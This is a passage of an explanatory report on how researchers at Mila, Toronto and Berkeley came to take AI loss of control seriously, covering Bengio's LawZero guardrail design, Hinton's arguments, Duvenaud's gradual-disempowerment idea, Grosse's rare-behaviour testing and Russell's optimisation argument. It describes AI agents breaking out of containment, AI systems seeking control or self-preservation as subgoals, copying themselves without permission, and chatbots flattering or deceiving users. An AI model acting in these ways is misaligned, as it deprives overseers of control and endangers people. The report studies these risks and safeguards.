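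### How well the objections hold up

AI's dependence on people is less reassuring than it first seems. A system that needs people to run power stations does not need eight billion of them, or need them to be free, so people could lose control long before AI was self-sufficient. Companies are also trying to end the dependence. Krueger told parliament that they want to build systems that can do anything humans do, including robotics. He expects people to hand political power to those systems even if nobody loses control of them quickly, because they will make decisions too fast for humans to take a meaningful part. People could halt automation while AI still depends on them, but only if someone is willing to. No single step towards an automated economy would look like the dangerous one, and each would make money for whoever took it.

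Krueger doubts that people would recognise the danger in time, because existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He thinks that superintelligent AI could be about five years away if nobody acts, and that waiting for more evidence would leave too little time to negotiate an international response.

The comparison with Pascal's wager is a good objection to anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss. Bengio does not do that, because he thinks loss of control is plausible. Whether the comparison applies to him depends on whether extinction is very unlikely, so it adds little to the argument about biology and checkpoints. Richards and colleagues also asked why people who took the risk seriously did not want to outlaw GPUs, the chips used to train AI, or control research as tightly as nuclear weapons. They expected most researchers to reject both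 ideas. Krueger has since told parliament that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, while Bengio wants governments to license developers.

In the interviews, Richards compared AI researchers to climate scientists in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to look more like that of climate science around 2000. He also expected a world of many specialised AI services to come before AI agents. That forecast looks wrong, since by 2026 companies were deploying agents widely, and some agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. It is not clear whether those incidents meet Richards's standard. He still studies how rodents move, but that doesn't show whether he has changed his mind, since a neuroscientist can do such work and also worry about AI.

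Sridhar's main doubt was about remedies. She argued that everyone knows the way to limit climate change is to emit less, while researchers seriously disagree about whether pausing AI development would make it safer. Better evidence of danger would not settle that question. Bengio and Krueger agree about the danger but recommend quite different things.

### A new director with other priorities

On 28 March 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director and became its founder and scientific adviser. He said his work on AI safety took a lot of time and was difficult to combine with the director's administrative duties (Mila, 2025). He stayed on Mila's scientific council and continued to supervise dozens of students. Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal led the institute's research until September, when Hugo Larochelle took over.

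Larochelle had trained with two of the field's founders who were worried about AI, doing his doctorate with Bengio and postdoctoral work with Hinton. He had also co-founded a machine learning company that Twitter bought in 2015 and led Google's AI laboratory in Montreal. According to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, he wanted to keep the quality of research high, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new startups. He called himself "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses could already adopt it widely. That November he told Hemmadi (2025) that academics still had a significant role in advancing AI and in making sure people used it to tackle major social and environmental problems.

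If teachers reliably passed concern about loss of control on to their students, Larochelle should have been among the first to show it. He may share more of Bengio's fears than he mentioned in interviews about his new job. As director, he also has to represent professors who disagree with one another, and Bengio left the post partly because he no longer had time for that sort of work.

Mila has acted on the commercial priorities by setting up a Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, an investment firm, to turn scientific talent into what Mila calls "frontier AI startups". Canada's AI institutes had also asked the federal government to help create a C$75 million fund for companies led by scientists, according to a letter The Logic obtained through an access to information request.

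In February 2026 the Quebec government announced a C$36 million grant to Mila under the province's five-year innovation strategy (BetaKit, *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*). Bengio attended the announcement, but none of the money was for LawZero, his separate safety laboratory. According to Mila (2026), the grant is meant to strengthen its academic network, train and attract talent, and speed up business adoption of AI. The ministers spoke about wealth, competitiveness and ethical AI. Neither they nor Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, mentioned loss of control in their statements.

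Some people in Canadian industry thought that Bengio's and Hinton's warnings were doing damage. In *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* (Patriquin, 2025), Nicole Janssen argued that frightening predictions had left Canadians knowing too little about AI, and that companies were therefore slower to adopt it. Janssen co-founded the AI consultancy AltaML and sits with Bengio on the council that advises the federal government on AI. Benjamin Bergen, the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, said that people with no optimism about the future should not work in technology. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, valued the two men's commitment but wondered whether others should lead on other aspects of innovation.

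Patriquin had some sympathy with the critics. He was in the audience in April 2023 when Bengio said chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years, and that had not happened by the end of 2025. Patriquin also cites a 2025 KPMG survey in which Canada ranked below all but a few countries for AI training and literacy, but the survey is weak evidence for Janssen's explanation. Americans and Europeans heard the same warnings, and poor training programmes or cautious managers could just as easily explain Canada's low ranking.

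Bengio answered that scientists have a duty to warn the public about significant risks, and that safety makes AI trustworthy enough for sustained growth. His second point has some support in business. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin the following summer that a gap in trust was widening. People cross bridges without worrying because engineers, inspectors and a professional body vouch for them, he said, and AI has no equivalent. Major insurers have also been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. If Forde is right, companies hesitate partly because the products are unreliable, and more optimism from professors would not fix that.

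### How much of Mila works on safety?

In November 2026, Mila's website listed six strategic priorities: health, responsible AI, the environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. Safety was not one of them, though responsible AI could cover some of it. The courses and projects on the site mostly fit the ethics and fairness framing. They included a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, a project on biased language and a programme for Indigenous people in AI.

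Some of the work at Mila that is described as "safety" or "alignment" has little to do with whether people can keep control of advanced AI. One project is titled "AI Alignment for Inclusion", and in March 2026 Mila launched its first national hackathon on the safety of chatbots in youth mental health. The hackathon's subject is worth studying, because chatbots can do teenagers serious harm. But counting how often the words "safety" and "alignment" appear would exaggerate how much Mila has changed.

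New appointments suggest the same. Mila's *Professor Matt Kusner Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* describes his work on privacy, regulation and the evaluation of machine learning. Catherine Régis, a law professor at Mila, became a co-chair at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, according to Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report*. Both do work that could help prevent a catastrophe, but of these appointments, Mila explained only Krueger's in terms of extinction.

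Mila had more than 90 papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the first 19 listed by Mila (2026) is about loss of control. One is about fairness, two are about improving AI agents, and another analyses the inner workings of language models, which could be useful for safety. This is a small sample. Even if 15% of Mila's papers there were about loss of control, a random sample of 19 would contain none about one time in twenty. Titles also don't always show what a paper is for.

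Counting professors gives a similar result. Bengio and Krueger, two of Mila's roughly 140 professors (about 1.4%), clearly work on loss of control. If another ten do closely related research on interpretability, robustness or dangerous capabilities, the share is still under 9%. This is only an estimate, because the boundary is vague and a professor may spend one day a week on the subject. But only a very broad definition of safety research would include most of Mila.

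Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar had feared that talk of extinction would push aside work on present harms. That has not visibly happened, at least at Mila. Business adoption seems more likely than extinction risk to draw the institute's attention away from that work.

### What LawZero is building

Bengio started work on what became LawZero in spring 2024, about a year before he gave up the directorship, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). He launched the non-profit in June 2025. It reportedly raised US$30 million from donors at first and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and Sam Ramadori, its co-president, thought it could reach 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. Ramadori had previously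 run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes building management systems.

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to reason about evidence and report what is probably true. It is intended to have no goals of its own and to avoid the flattery and deception that Bengio blames on the training of commercial chatbots. Patriquin describes a model built on statements that are demonstrably true or false, such as "humans breathe oxygen" or "the earth is flat". If this works, the system would have no incentive to tell users what they want to hear or to keep itself switched on.

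Scientist AI's first use would probably be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a set of files. Scientist AI would estimate how likely this is to cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate were above some limit. Unlike the agent, Scientist AI would have no goals. LawZero also hopes to use the technology for scientific discovery and for understanding the risks of AI (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

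The design depends on honesty carrying over from easy questions to hard ones. A guardrail has to make judgements such as whether a new piece of software will be harmless once a million people are using it, which researchers cannot check in advance the way they can check an answer about oxygen. The guardrail also has to predict consequences about as well as the agent it supervises, or the agent may find harmful actions that look safe. LawZero therefore needs a lot of computing power even though it does not want to build an agent.

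Companies would also have to install the guardrail and obey it. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program around it, which is the worry Bengio raised about oracles in 2023. Catherine Saine, who left Mila in late 2025 and is now a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. It might also eventually offer its own alternative to ChatGPT. Ramadori said the staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

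Krueger and Bengio are the two Mila professors most clearly worried about extinction, but Krueger is less hopeful that research can prevent it. He told parliament that interpretability, testing and alignment were all technically inadequate, and he does not expect any amount of money to produce reliable safety tests in the foreseeable future. He did not discuss Scientist AI, which is designed to avoid giving a system goals. But he wants governments to slow or pause AI development first, while Bengio has become more confident that researchers can build something safe.

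### Public money, and a separate organisation

In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September the two governments committed funding that LawZero (2026) announced as "up to" C$300 million, so the final total could be lower than the C$300 million some headlines reported. LawZero plans to hire more scientists, open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

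If LawZero receives the full amount, that will be more than eight times Quebec's grant to Mila and more than twice what Canada promised for its entire 2017 AI strategy. This lends some support to Sridhar's concern about where money would go. It is hard to say whether the governments would otherwise have spent any of it on fairness research, since they had other reasons for the investment. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and computing infrastructure in Canada does that whether or not Scientist AI works.

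Bengio became worried more than three years before the government money arrived, so the money cannot explain his concern, but it may affect LawZero's independence. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes LawZero as saying that it is a non-profit so that it stays "insulated from market and government pressures". The Canadian and German governments both want a domestic AI industry, and an organisation that depends on them for most of its budget may find it harder to criticise them.

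The day after the LawZero announcement, Solomon confirmed that the federal government would also fund Mila, which would lead the national strategy's work on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can usually download and modify. Mila would work with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026) quotes Solomon as saying that the money was "in the tens of millions". Mila's new role is in some tension with Bengio's 2023 argument for limiting access to the most powerful systems. The two can be compatible if Mila's models are modest tools for businesses, but would conflict if open models came close to the most capable ones.

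Mila incubated LawZero, and many of LawZero's researchers have ties to the institute. LawZero's office is on the second floor of Mila's headquarters. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* credits the institute with leading LawZero's launch in Canada. Some of the change at Mila has therefore taken place in an organisation that does not appear in Mila's list of professors or its strategic priorities.

A separate body had practical advantages. Scientist AI needs engineers to work on one design for years with expensive computers, while professors at a university institute have their own students and grants. A director could not have ordered Richards to work on it, and few academics would want a director to have that power. Founding LawZero also meant that Bengio needed support only from donors, two governments and enough people who already agreed with him, and did not have to persuade his colleagues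 that extinction should be a priority.

This arrangement makes it difficult to tell how much his colleagues' views have changed. Krueger told parliament that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time, and he is well placed to know, but people who worry about extinction are also more likely to talk to him about it. Opportunities for students have changed more clearly. When Krueger arrived in 2013, he found nobody at Mila working on the risk that worried him. A student with the same worry can now ask him or Bengio for supervision and look for a job on the second floor.

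## Toronto: Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues

In early May 2023, about six weeks after Bengio signed the March open letter, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, where he had worked since it bought his company in 2013. He had also kept his ties to the University of Toronto. He now thought AI might wipe out humanity. Like Bengio, he had talked about AI's dangers for years.

### What he feared before 2023

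Hinton's earlier worries were mostly about what people would do with AI. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that he loathed autonomous weapons and had left a job in the United States over government funding of the field. In *Geoff Hinton* (BBVA, 2017), published when he won a prize from the Spanish bank's foundation, he said he was more concerned about autonomous weapons than about intelligent machines.

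Hinton had gone further in 2015, at a Royal Society conference in London where he and Nick Bostrom both spoke. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, records their conversation afterwards. Hinton expected researchers to achieve AI "no sooner than 2070", and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

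The magazine's reporter asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother, he added, because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton therefore accepted an important part of the argument for loss of control eight years before he left Google. In 2023 he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence. His 2015 remarks support that account, since he put the danger more than 50 years away, beyond his likely lifetime, without refuting the argument for it.

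By May 2023 Hinton thought AI could become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five". Bengio later heard Hinton speak on the subject and published the same range that August, so the two forecasts were not independent.

### The joke and the hardware

Hinton gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that PaLM, a large language model built at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus.

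Jokes are a reasonable informal test of understanding because the funny part usually goes unsaid. One old joke is about a book on anti-gravity that is impossible to put down. Explaining it requires recognizing that "impossible to put down" describes both a gripping book and a floating one, and that the speaker means both. Google said the jokes in its demonstration were new and did not appear on the web, so PaLM could not simply have copied an existing explanation. But a handful of jokes is weaker evidence than an experiment, and a researcher impressed by one explanation may forget the ones that failed.

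PaLM's ability to explain jokes cannot alone account for when Hinton changed his mind. Google presented PaLM in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT and 13 months before he resigned. He had an early view of what was coming, since Google had built chatbots that it chose not to release. But *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes an interview in which he described his change of mind in spring 2023 as sudden.

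The second reason came from his own research. Towards the end of his time at Google, Hinton was looking for ways to run neural networks on analogue hardware, which would use far less power than digital computers. A digital computer treats every voltage as either a 0 or a 1. This wastes energy, but it lets two machines running the same program do exactly the same thing. In an analogue circuit, a component's conductance can represent a weight, the strength of one connection in the network. The current through the component is then the incoming voltage multiplied by the weight, so the circuit does the multiplication with very little energy.

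The drawback is that no two analogue components are quite alike, so a network has to learn weights that suit its own circuit, and those weights are of little use in any other. When the hardware breaks, what the network has learned is lost. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a December 2022 paper, "The Forward-Forward Algorithm".

Brains have the same limitation. They run on about 30 watts, by Hinton's figure, and each is wired differently. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the networks that imitated them. Working on a more brainlike computer made him notice that digital computers waste electricity but can make exact copies in return.

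### What copies can do

Suppose a company runs two identical copies of a model and gives them different books. Each copy reads a passage and calculates how every one of its weights should change to predict that passage better. One copy calculates that a particular weight should rise from 0.50 to 0.54, and the other calculates that it should fall to 0.48. The copies exchange these changes, average them and both set the weight to 0.51. They do this for all their weights at once, so they remain identical, and each has learned from a passage that only the other one read. A company can do the same with thousands of copies.

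The averaging works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Connections in different people's brains don't correspond so exactly, so people have to share what they know in sentences. The listener gradually adjusts their own connections until they could have said the sentence themselves. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, at a conference two days after his resignation became news, gave the example of teaching someone quantum mechanics, which he called a long and painful process.

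A rough calculation gives a sense of the difference. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all of them. At that rate it would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 13,000 years, to read the weights aloud. A data link running at 100 gigabits per second would carry them in under three minutes, which is about 2.6 billion times as fast. Hinton's own claim is of this size. In University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), he says that future systems will be "billions of times better at sharing information than we are".

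This comparison is flawed because raw bits don't measure knowledge. The 39 bits per second measure how unpredictable the syllables are, and a few syllables can be very useful to someone who already knows how to use them. "The bridge is closed" takes about a second to say and can save a driver an hour. Weights, meanwhile, contain many unneeded bits. Engineers can often store them at 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of performance, which would cut the 13,000 years to about 3,300.

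The exchange between copies is even more wasteful. If the copies read four million words in total before they average their changes, the text comes to 64 million bits, at 16 bits a word. Each copy then sends out 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weight changes, which is 250,000 times as many, even though the copies cannot have learned more about the world from the text than it contained.

"Billions of times better" is therefore true of the cable but greatly exaggerates the difference in learning. Hinton still has a good point about experience. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 2.6 billion words. A thousand copies of a model can each read that much, and every copy can end up with what all of them learned. People also pool their experience, in libraries and universities, but each new student has to learn it from the beginning. Hinton's example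 is a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that most doctors never see.

Hinton overstated how much copies of a model were sharing knowledge in 2023. Brown quotes him as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. That describes training, but the copies of GPT-4 that answered the public's questions did not change their weights while in use, so none of them learned from its own conversations or from the others'.

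Hinton also suggested that GPT-4's learning algorithm might be much better than the brain's. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person (a thousand times more, he said at the conference Brown reported on). This inference is weaker than the one about copies, because GPT-4 had read vastly more than any person could, and a brain uses many of its connections for things like walking and seeing, which GPT-4 did not have to do in the same way.

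This alone does not make AI dangerous, since a better learner might still help people. Hinton makes the familiar argument that the danger comes from control being useful for almost any goal. He compares an AI to a baby that keeps dropping its spoon to make its mother pick it up. He also argues from evolution that if several superhuman systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to humans may not help it do so. This argument assumes that systems can copy themselves without permission, and it applies to digital systems because they are easy to copy. Bengio used Hinton's point about hardware in his own forecast.

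### A colleague who worried earlier

Hinton told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". David Duvenaud, a younger professor in his department and a co-founder of the Vector Institute, had worried about them earlier. On 2 February 2022, two months before PaLM and ten months before ChatGPT, Duvenaud gave an interview for a series with AI researchers. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates (2022) asked what worried him most about AI.

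Duvenaud said his fears were fairly mainstream among safety researchers. They included "some runaway event of more powerful machines", or machines that made themselves more powerful. He was as worried about ordinary governments and social movements, which he thought could permanently ruin civilisation on their own. North Korea had been stable for 70 years, he said, and AI would make that sort of control easier.

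He then described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. Employers have a huge incentive to replace workers, who are unruly and unreliable, so he said most people would eventually stop being economically useful. Civilisation currently needs people to run it, even in horrible jobs, and he thought people would inevitably lose power once they were no longer needed. He compared them to monkeys, which can now do nothing about their own future because humans are slightly smarter and want slightly different things. By the time people noticed that opaque systems were making most decisions, switching them off would be economically devastating, and anyone who called for a return to human control would be easy to ignore.

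This mechanism avoids some of the objections that Richards and his colleagues at Mila raised a year later. It does not require an AI to hunt anyone or to have any particular goal, and people take each step willingly because it benefits them. It does assume that political power depends on economic usefulness. Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work and have plenty of votes, though they live among workers who expect to retire. "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Duvenaud, David Krueger and others, develops the same idea at length.

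In 2022, Duvenaud already thought that expensive AI systems might do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well in five or ten years, and that everything could change very quickly five or ten years after that. He called these dates the most likely but allowed for a delay of another decade or two.

He had read safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch and had spent hundreds of hours thinking about advanced AI, so his concern is hard to attribute to surprise at a chatbot. He called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" and said the people in it were a "surprisingly awesome group", honest with themselves to a degree he had rarely seen. This is an unusually direct statement of peer influence for a researcher, though the peers were mostly outside his university.

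Although Duvenaud was worried, he had done little safety research. In the interview, he estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on it, and he was ashamed of having abandoned several papers halfway. One problem he described was how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. For example, if a distracted driver crashes, the machine must not conclude that the driver wanted to crash. He had thought such points were too obvious to publish, but then other people published them. His main research was on something else, which he found fun and could do without a giant team.

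He said his colleagues had certainly heard of AI safety by then and that it was entering the mainstream. He had mixed feelings about this, because the field's obscurity kept some people away, but he feared that growth would fill it with people who cared more about status. He could imagine a big AI safety institute that worked only on self-driving cars. He was also impatient with the ethics and fairness framing, and thought journalists had misled his colleagues about bias in the court software that ProPublica investigated.

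### The Schwartz Reisman Institute

The University of Toronto already had an institute that could take up the subject. In 2019 the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the university C$100 million for a new building and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. The institute was to study the ethical and social implications of AI and other technologies. Its first director was Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist.

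In 2024 the institute gave five-year chairs to Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, another computer scientist at Toronto. David Lie, a specialist in computer security, became its director that year. Lie says in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that one of his top priorities is to make the institute and the university the main places in Canada, and perhaps the world, for AI safety research and discussion. Grosse looked forward to working on "catastrophic risks from AI", and Duvenaud's research by then included tests for dangerous capabilities.

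Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* describes Grosse's project for a 2024 fellowship. The project is a good example of the research such a chair funds. He wants developers to be able to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, and he is working on two problems that stand in the way. One is identifying which properties of a model a stage of training has changed. The other is finding very rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or putting an upper bound on how often they happen. Ordinary testing is bad at this. If a model does something disastrous once in 100 million requests, a million tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, but a billion requests from the public would produce about ten disasters.

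Hinton is also based at the institute. In January 2026 the university announced a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support his work as a "global ambassador for AI safety", a role that mostly involves choosing which events and conversations to spend his time on. The university had promoted his warning from the start. In its *The Godfather in Conversation* (2023), he asks young researchers to compare how many people are improving AI with how many are trying to keep it under control, and to consider where they could make the most difference.

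Duvenaud and Hinton were worried before the funding arrived, and not because of it. Duvenaud had explained his fears two years before he got his chair, and Hinton had left a senior job at Google almost three years before the Good Ventures gift. But because of the 2019 donation, the university had chairs to offer professors who wanted to work on catastrophic risk, and an institute broad enough to house them. Schwartz and Reisman had funded an institute with a more general purpose, and the people who ran it later chose to emphasise safety.

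### Working for the company you study

When they received their chairs, Duvenaud and Grosse were also working at Anthropic, which develops some of the world's most powerful AI systems. Duvenaud has since left. LawZero's undated biography, *David Duvenaud*, lists him as the former leader of Anthropic's alignment evaluations team and a past adviser to Cohere. In January 2026, Grosse was still dividing his time between Toronto and Anthropic's alignment team.

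Safety researchers can learn things inside an AI company that they could hardly learn elsewhere. Grosse traces unexpected behaviour in AI systems to the training data that caused it, and a professor cannot do this for a company's leading models without access to their training data. Similarly, Hinton was at Google when it had chatbots that the public had not seen. Grosse says he still keeps a university post because academics can ask more fundamental questions and do forward-looking work that is not on any one company's critical path.

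The same arrangement gives the company some influence over the university. Lie expected the new chairs to help drive the institute's research agenda, and researchers tend to bring questions from one job to another. At Anthropic, those questions are mainly about how to make a powerful model safe, and less often about whether anyone should build it. The effect would be subtle and hard to detect. In Duvenaud's case, some of the influence clearly went the other way, because he had opinions about Anthropic before he worked there. In 2022 he called its kind of practical alignment research the least unsatisfying approach he could think of, but ultimately doomed.

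Whether a professor has a conflict of interest depends on the question. If Grosse publishes a method for finding rare behaviours, other researchers can test it, so his employer matters little. If a government asks him whether Anthropic's next model is safe enough to train, he has a conflict even if he answers honestly, because he would be judging the company that pays him. Investors could buy shares in Anthropic by November 2026, so any shares that staff own would make the conflict larger. Duvenaud hoped the institute would be credible enough to help governments with such decisions. For those, it would do better to rely on people with no stake in the answer and to treat Grosse as an expert witness.

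Disclosing both jobs helps, and the university did so in its announcement. Hinton doubted that disclosure was enough in his own case. One reason he left Google was that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even when nobody tells them what to say. Another was that he wanted to praise Google's conduct and thought he would be more believable from outside. Working for an AI company could also lead people to exaggerate the danger. Some sceptics suspect the companies of doing this, since a product that could end the world sounds impressive and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals.

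Researchers who study AI's present harms have the same problem. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student at Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies' funding of academics, including those who study AI ethics, with the tobacco industry's funding of health research.

### Vector's priorities

The Vector Institute has changed much less. Its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) opens with a message from the chair of the board, Ed Clark, about the C$3.9 billion that investors put into Ontario AI companies that year, up 50%. The chief executive, Glenda Crisp, follows with an estimate that AI will add C$298 billion to Canada's economy over the next decade. She says Vector's "defining challenge" is to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI ethically and fairly. Neither Clark nor Crisp mentions loss of control in these messages.

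A short passage on safety further on says that safe AI "is what makes innovation trustworthy" and names nine members of the Vector community who joined a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. These nine are about 0.6% of Vector's 1,488 researchers. The true share working on safety is higher, since the nine don't include Duvenaud and Grosse, who are both Vector faculty members. Another project, which tests whether AI models show fairness, empathy and ethical reasoning, belongs to the ethics and fairness framing.

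Vector's official mission is innovation and growth, and it writes its annual report for governments and sponsors, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. The report is therefore better evidence of what Vector thinks its funders want to hear than of what its scientists believe. In it, Vector celebrates an "AI scientist" from Jeff Clune's team at the University of British Columbia, a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Vector presents this as a faster way to make discoveries. Hinton might see it differently, because one of his greatest fears is AI that can develop its own successors.

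### Hinton in late 2026

Hinton's argument has changed little since 2023, but he now has more incidents to cite and is more specific about what governments should do. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He often says that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks that medicines are safe.

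Hinton's current example of a harmful subgoal is an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. This only partly reassures Hinton, because today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, and a much smarter one could take control simply because that is how to get things done. He gave that summer's attack on Hugging Face as an example.

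Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that month that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity was "not grounded on science". In an interview described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

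Huang is right that the number isn't based on data. Hinton said 50% when Lazarus pressed him for a number in 2023, reasoning that someone who understands very little should give two outcomes equal odds. That reasoning would produce a different number if there were three outcomes. He later told an interviewer quoted by Fortune that 10% to 20% was a "wild guess" and that experts could agree only on something between 1% and 99%. Since both figures were guesses, the drop from 50% doesn't mean that he has become less worried.

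His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, which was much too early. His guess of 2070 for human-level AI now looks much too late, and he has abandoned it. Because he has been wrong in both directions, other people have a reason to keep their own estimates wide, and a wide estimate includes the outcomes Hinton fears. His bus analogy is a less convincing reply, since a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, while a delay in medical research would harm people who are ill. Huang also has an interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells the chips.

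Hinton's most distinctive idea builds on the baby and its mother, which he gave in 2015 and again in 2023 as his only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports that by 2025 he was proposing that developers build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. Nobody knows how to do this. A baby can make its mother get up at night but cannot overrule her about a vaccination, so people looked after in this way would already have lost control and would be relying on the AI's kindness. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid that position.

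Hinton has also become keener to slow the technology down. In May 2023 he told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hinton was glad Anthropic warned people about the dangers, but was not convinced by its argument that it should press ahead in case China got there first. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow everything down, which is hard to reconcile with the image of a steering wheel and no brakes. Hinton still thought there was a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, the same words he had used three and a half years earlier, and said people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with it.

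## Berkeley: concern that came before the language models

Two of the safety researchers Duvenaud had read by 2022, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, had worked at Berkeley. People there took loss of control seriously much earlier than most of their counterparts in Montreal or Toronto, largely because of one professor, Stuart Russell. He began warning the public in 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, and his argument did not depend on language models.

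### From a textbook section to a public warning

Russell wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The first edition, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*) that he wrote it because people in AI weren't giving the question much thought. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances.

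He explained this lack of interest to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the funder Open Philanthropy grew. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), people associated the danger with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Some experts took any talk of risk as an attack on their field. But the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework to work in. Russell suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to create one. He expected useful results to take a few years, and doubted that government science funders would pay for much before then. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, also took part in the conversation.

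That May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". In November Russell joined an online debate about the essay *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) called the fear of an AI takeover a distraction. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, society has to deal with the drones whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them.

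Russell thought the danger lay in a machine's ability to make decisions that effectively achieve whatever objective it has. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces his argument that this objective may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will protect itself and gather resources to achieve its objective.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) illustrated the first step with a fact about optimisation. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a program controls a factory's output and emissions, but its objective counts only output. If more pollution allows even slightly more output, the program scores highest when emissions are at their maximum. This partly answers Lanier, since a machine that makes good enough decisions could obtain drones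 or persuade people to act for it. Lanier was right that no such machine existed in 2014.

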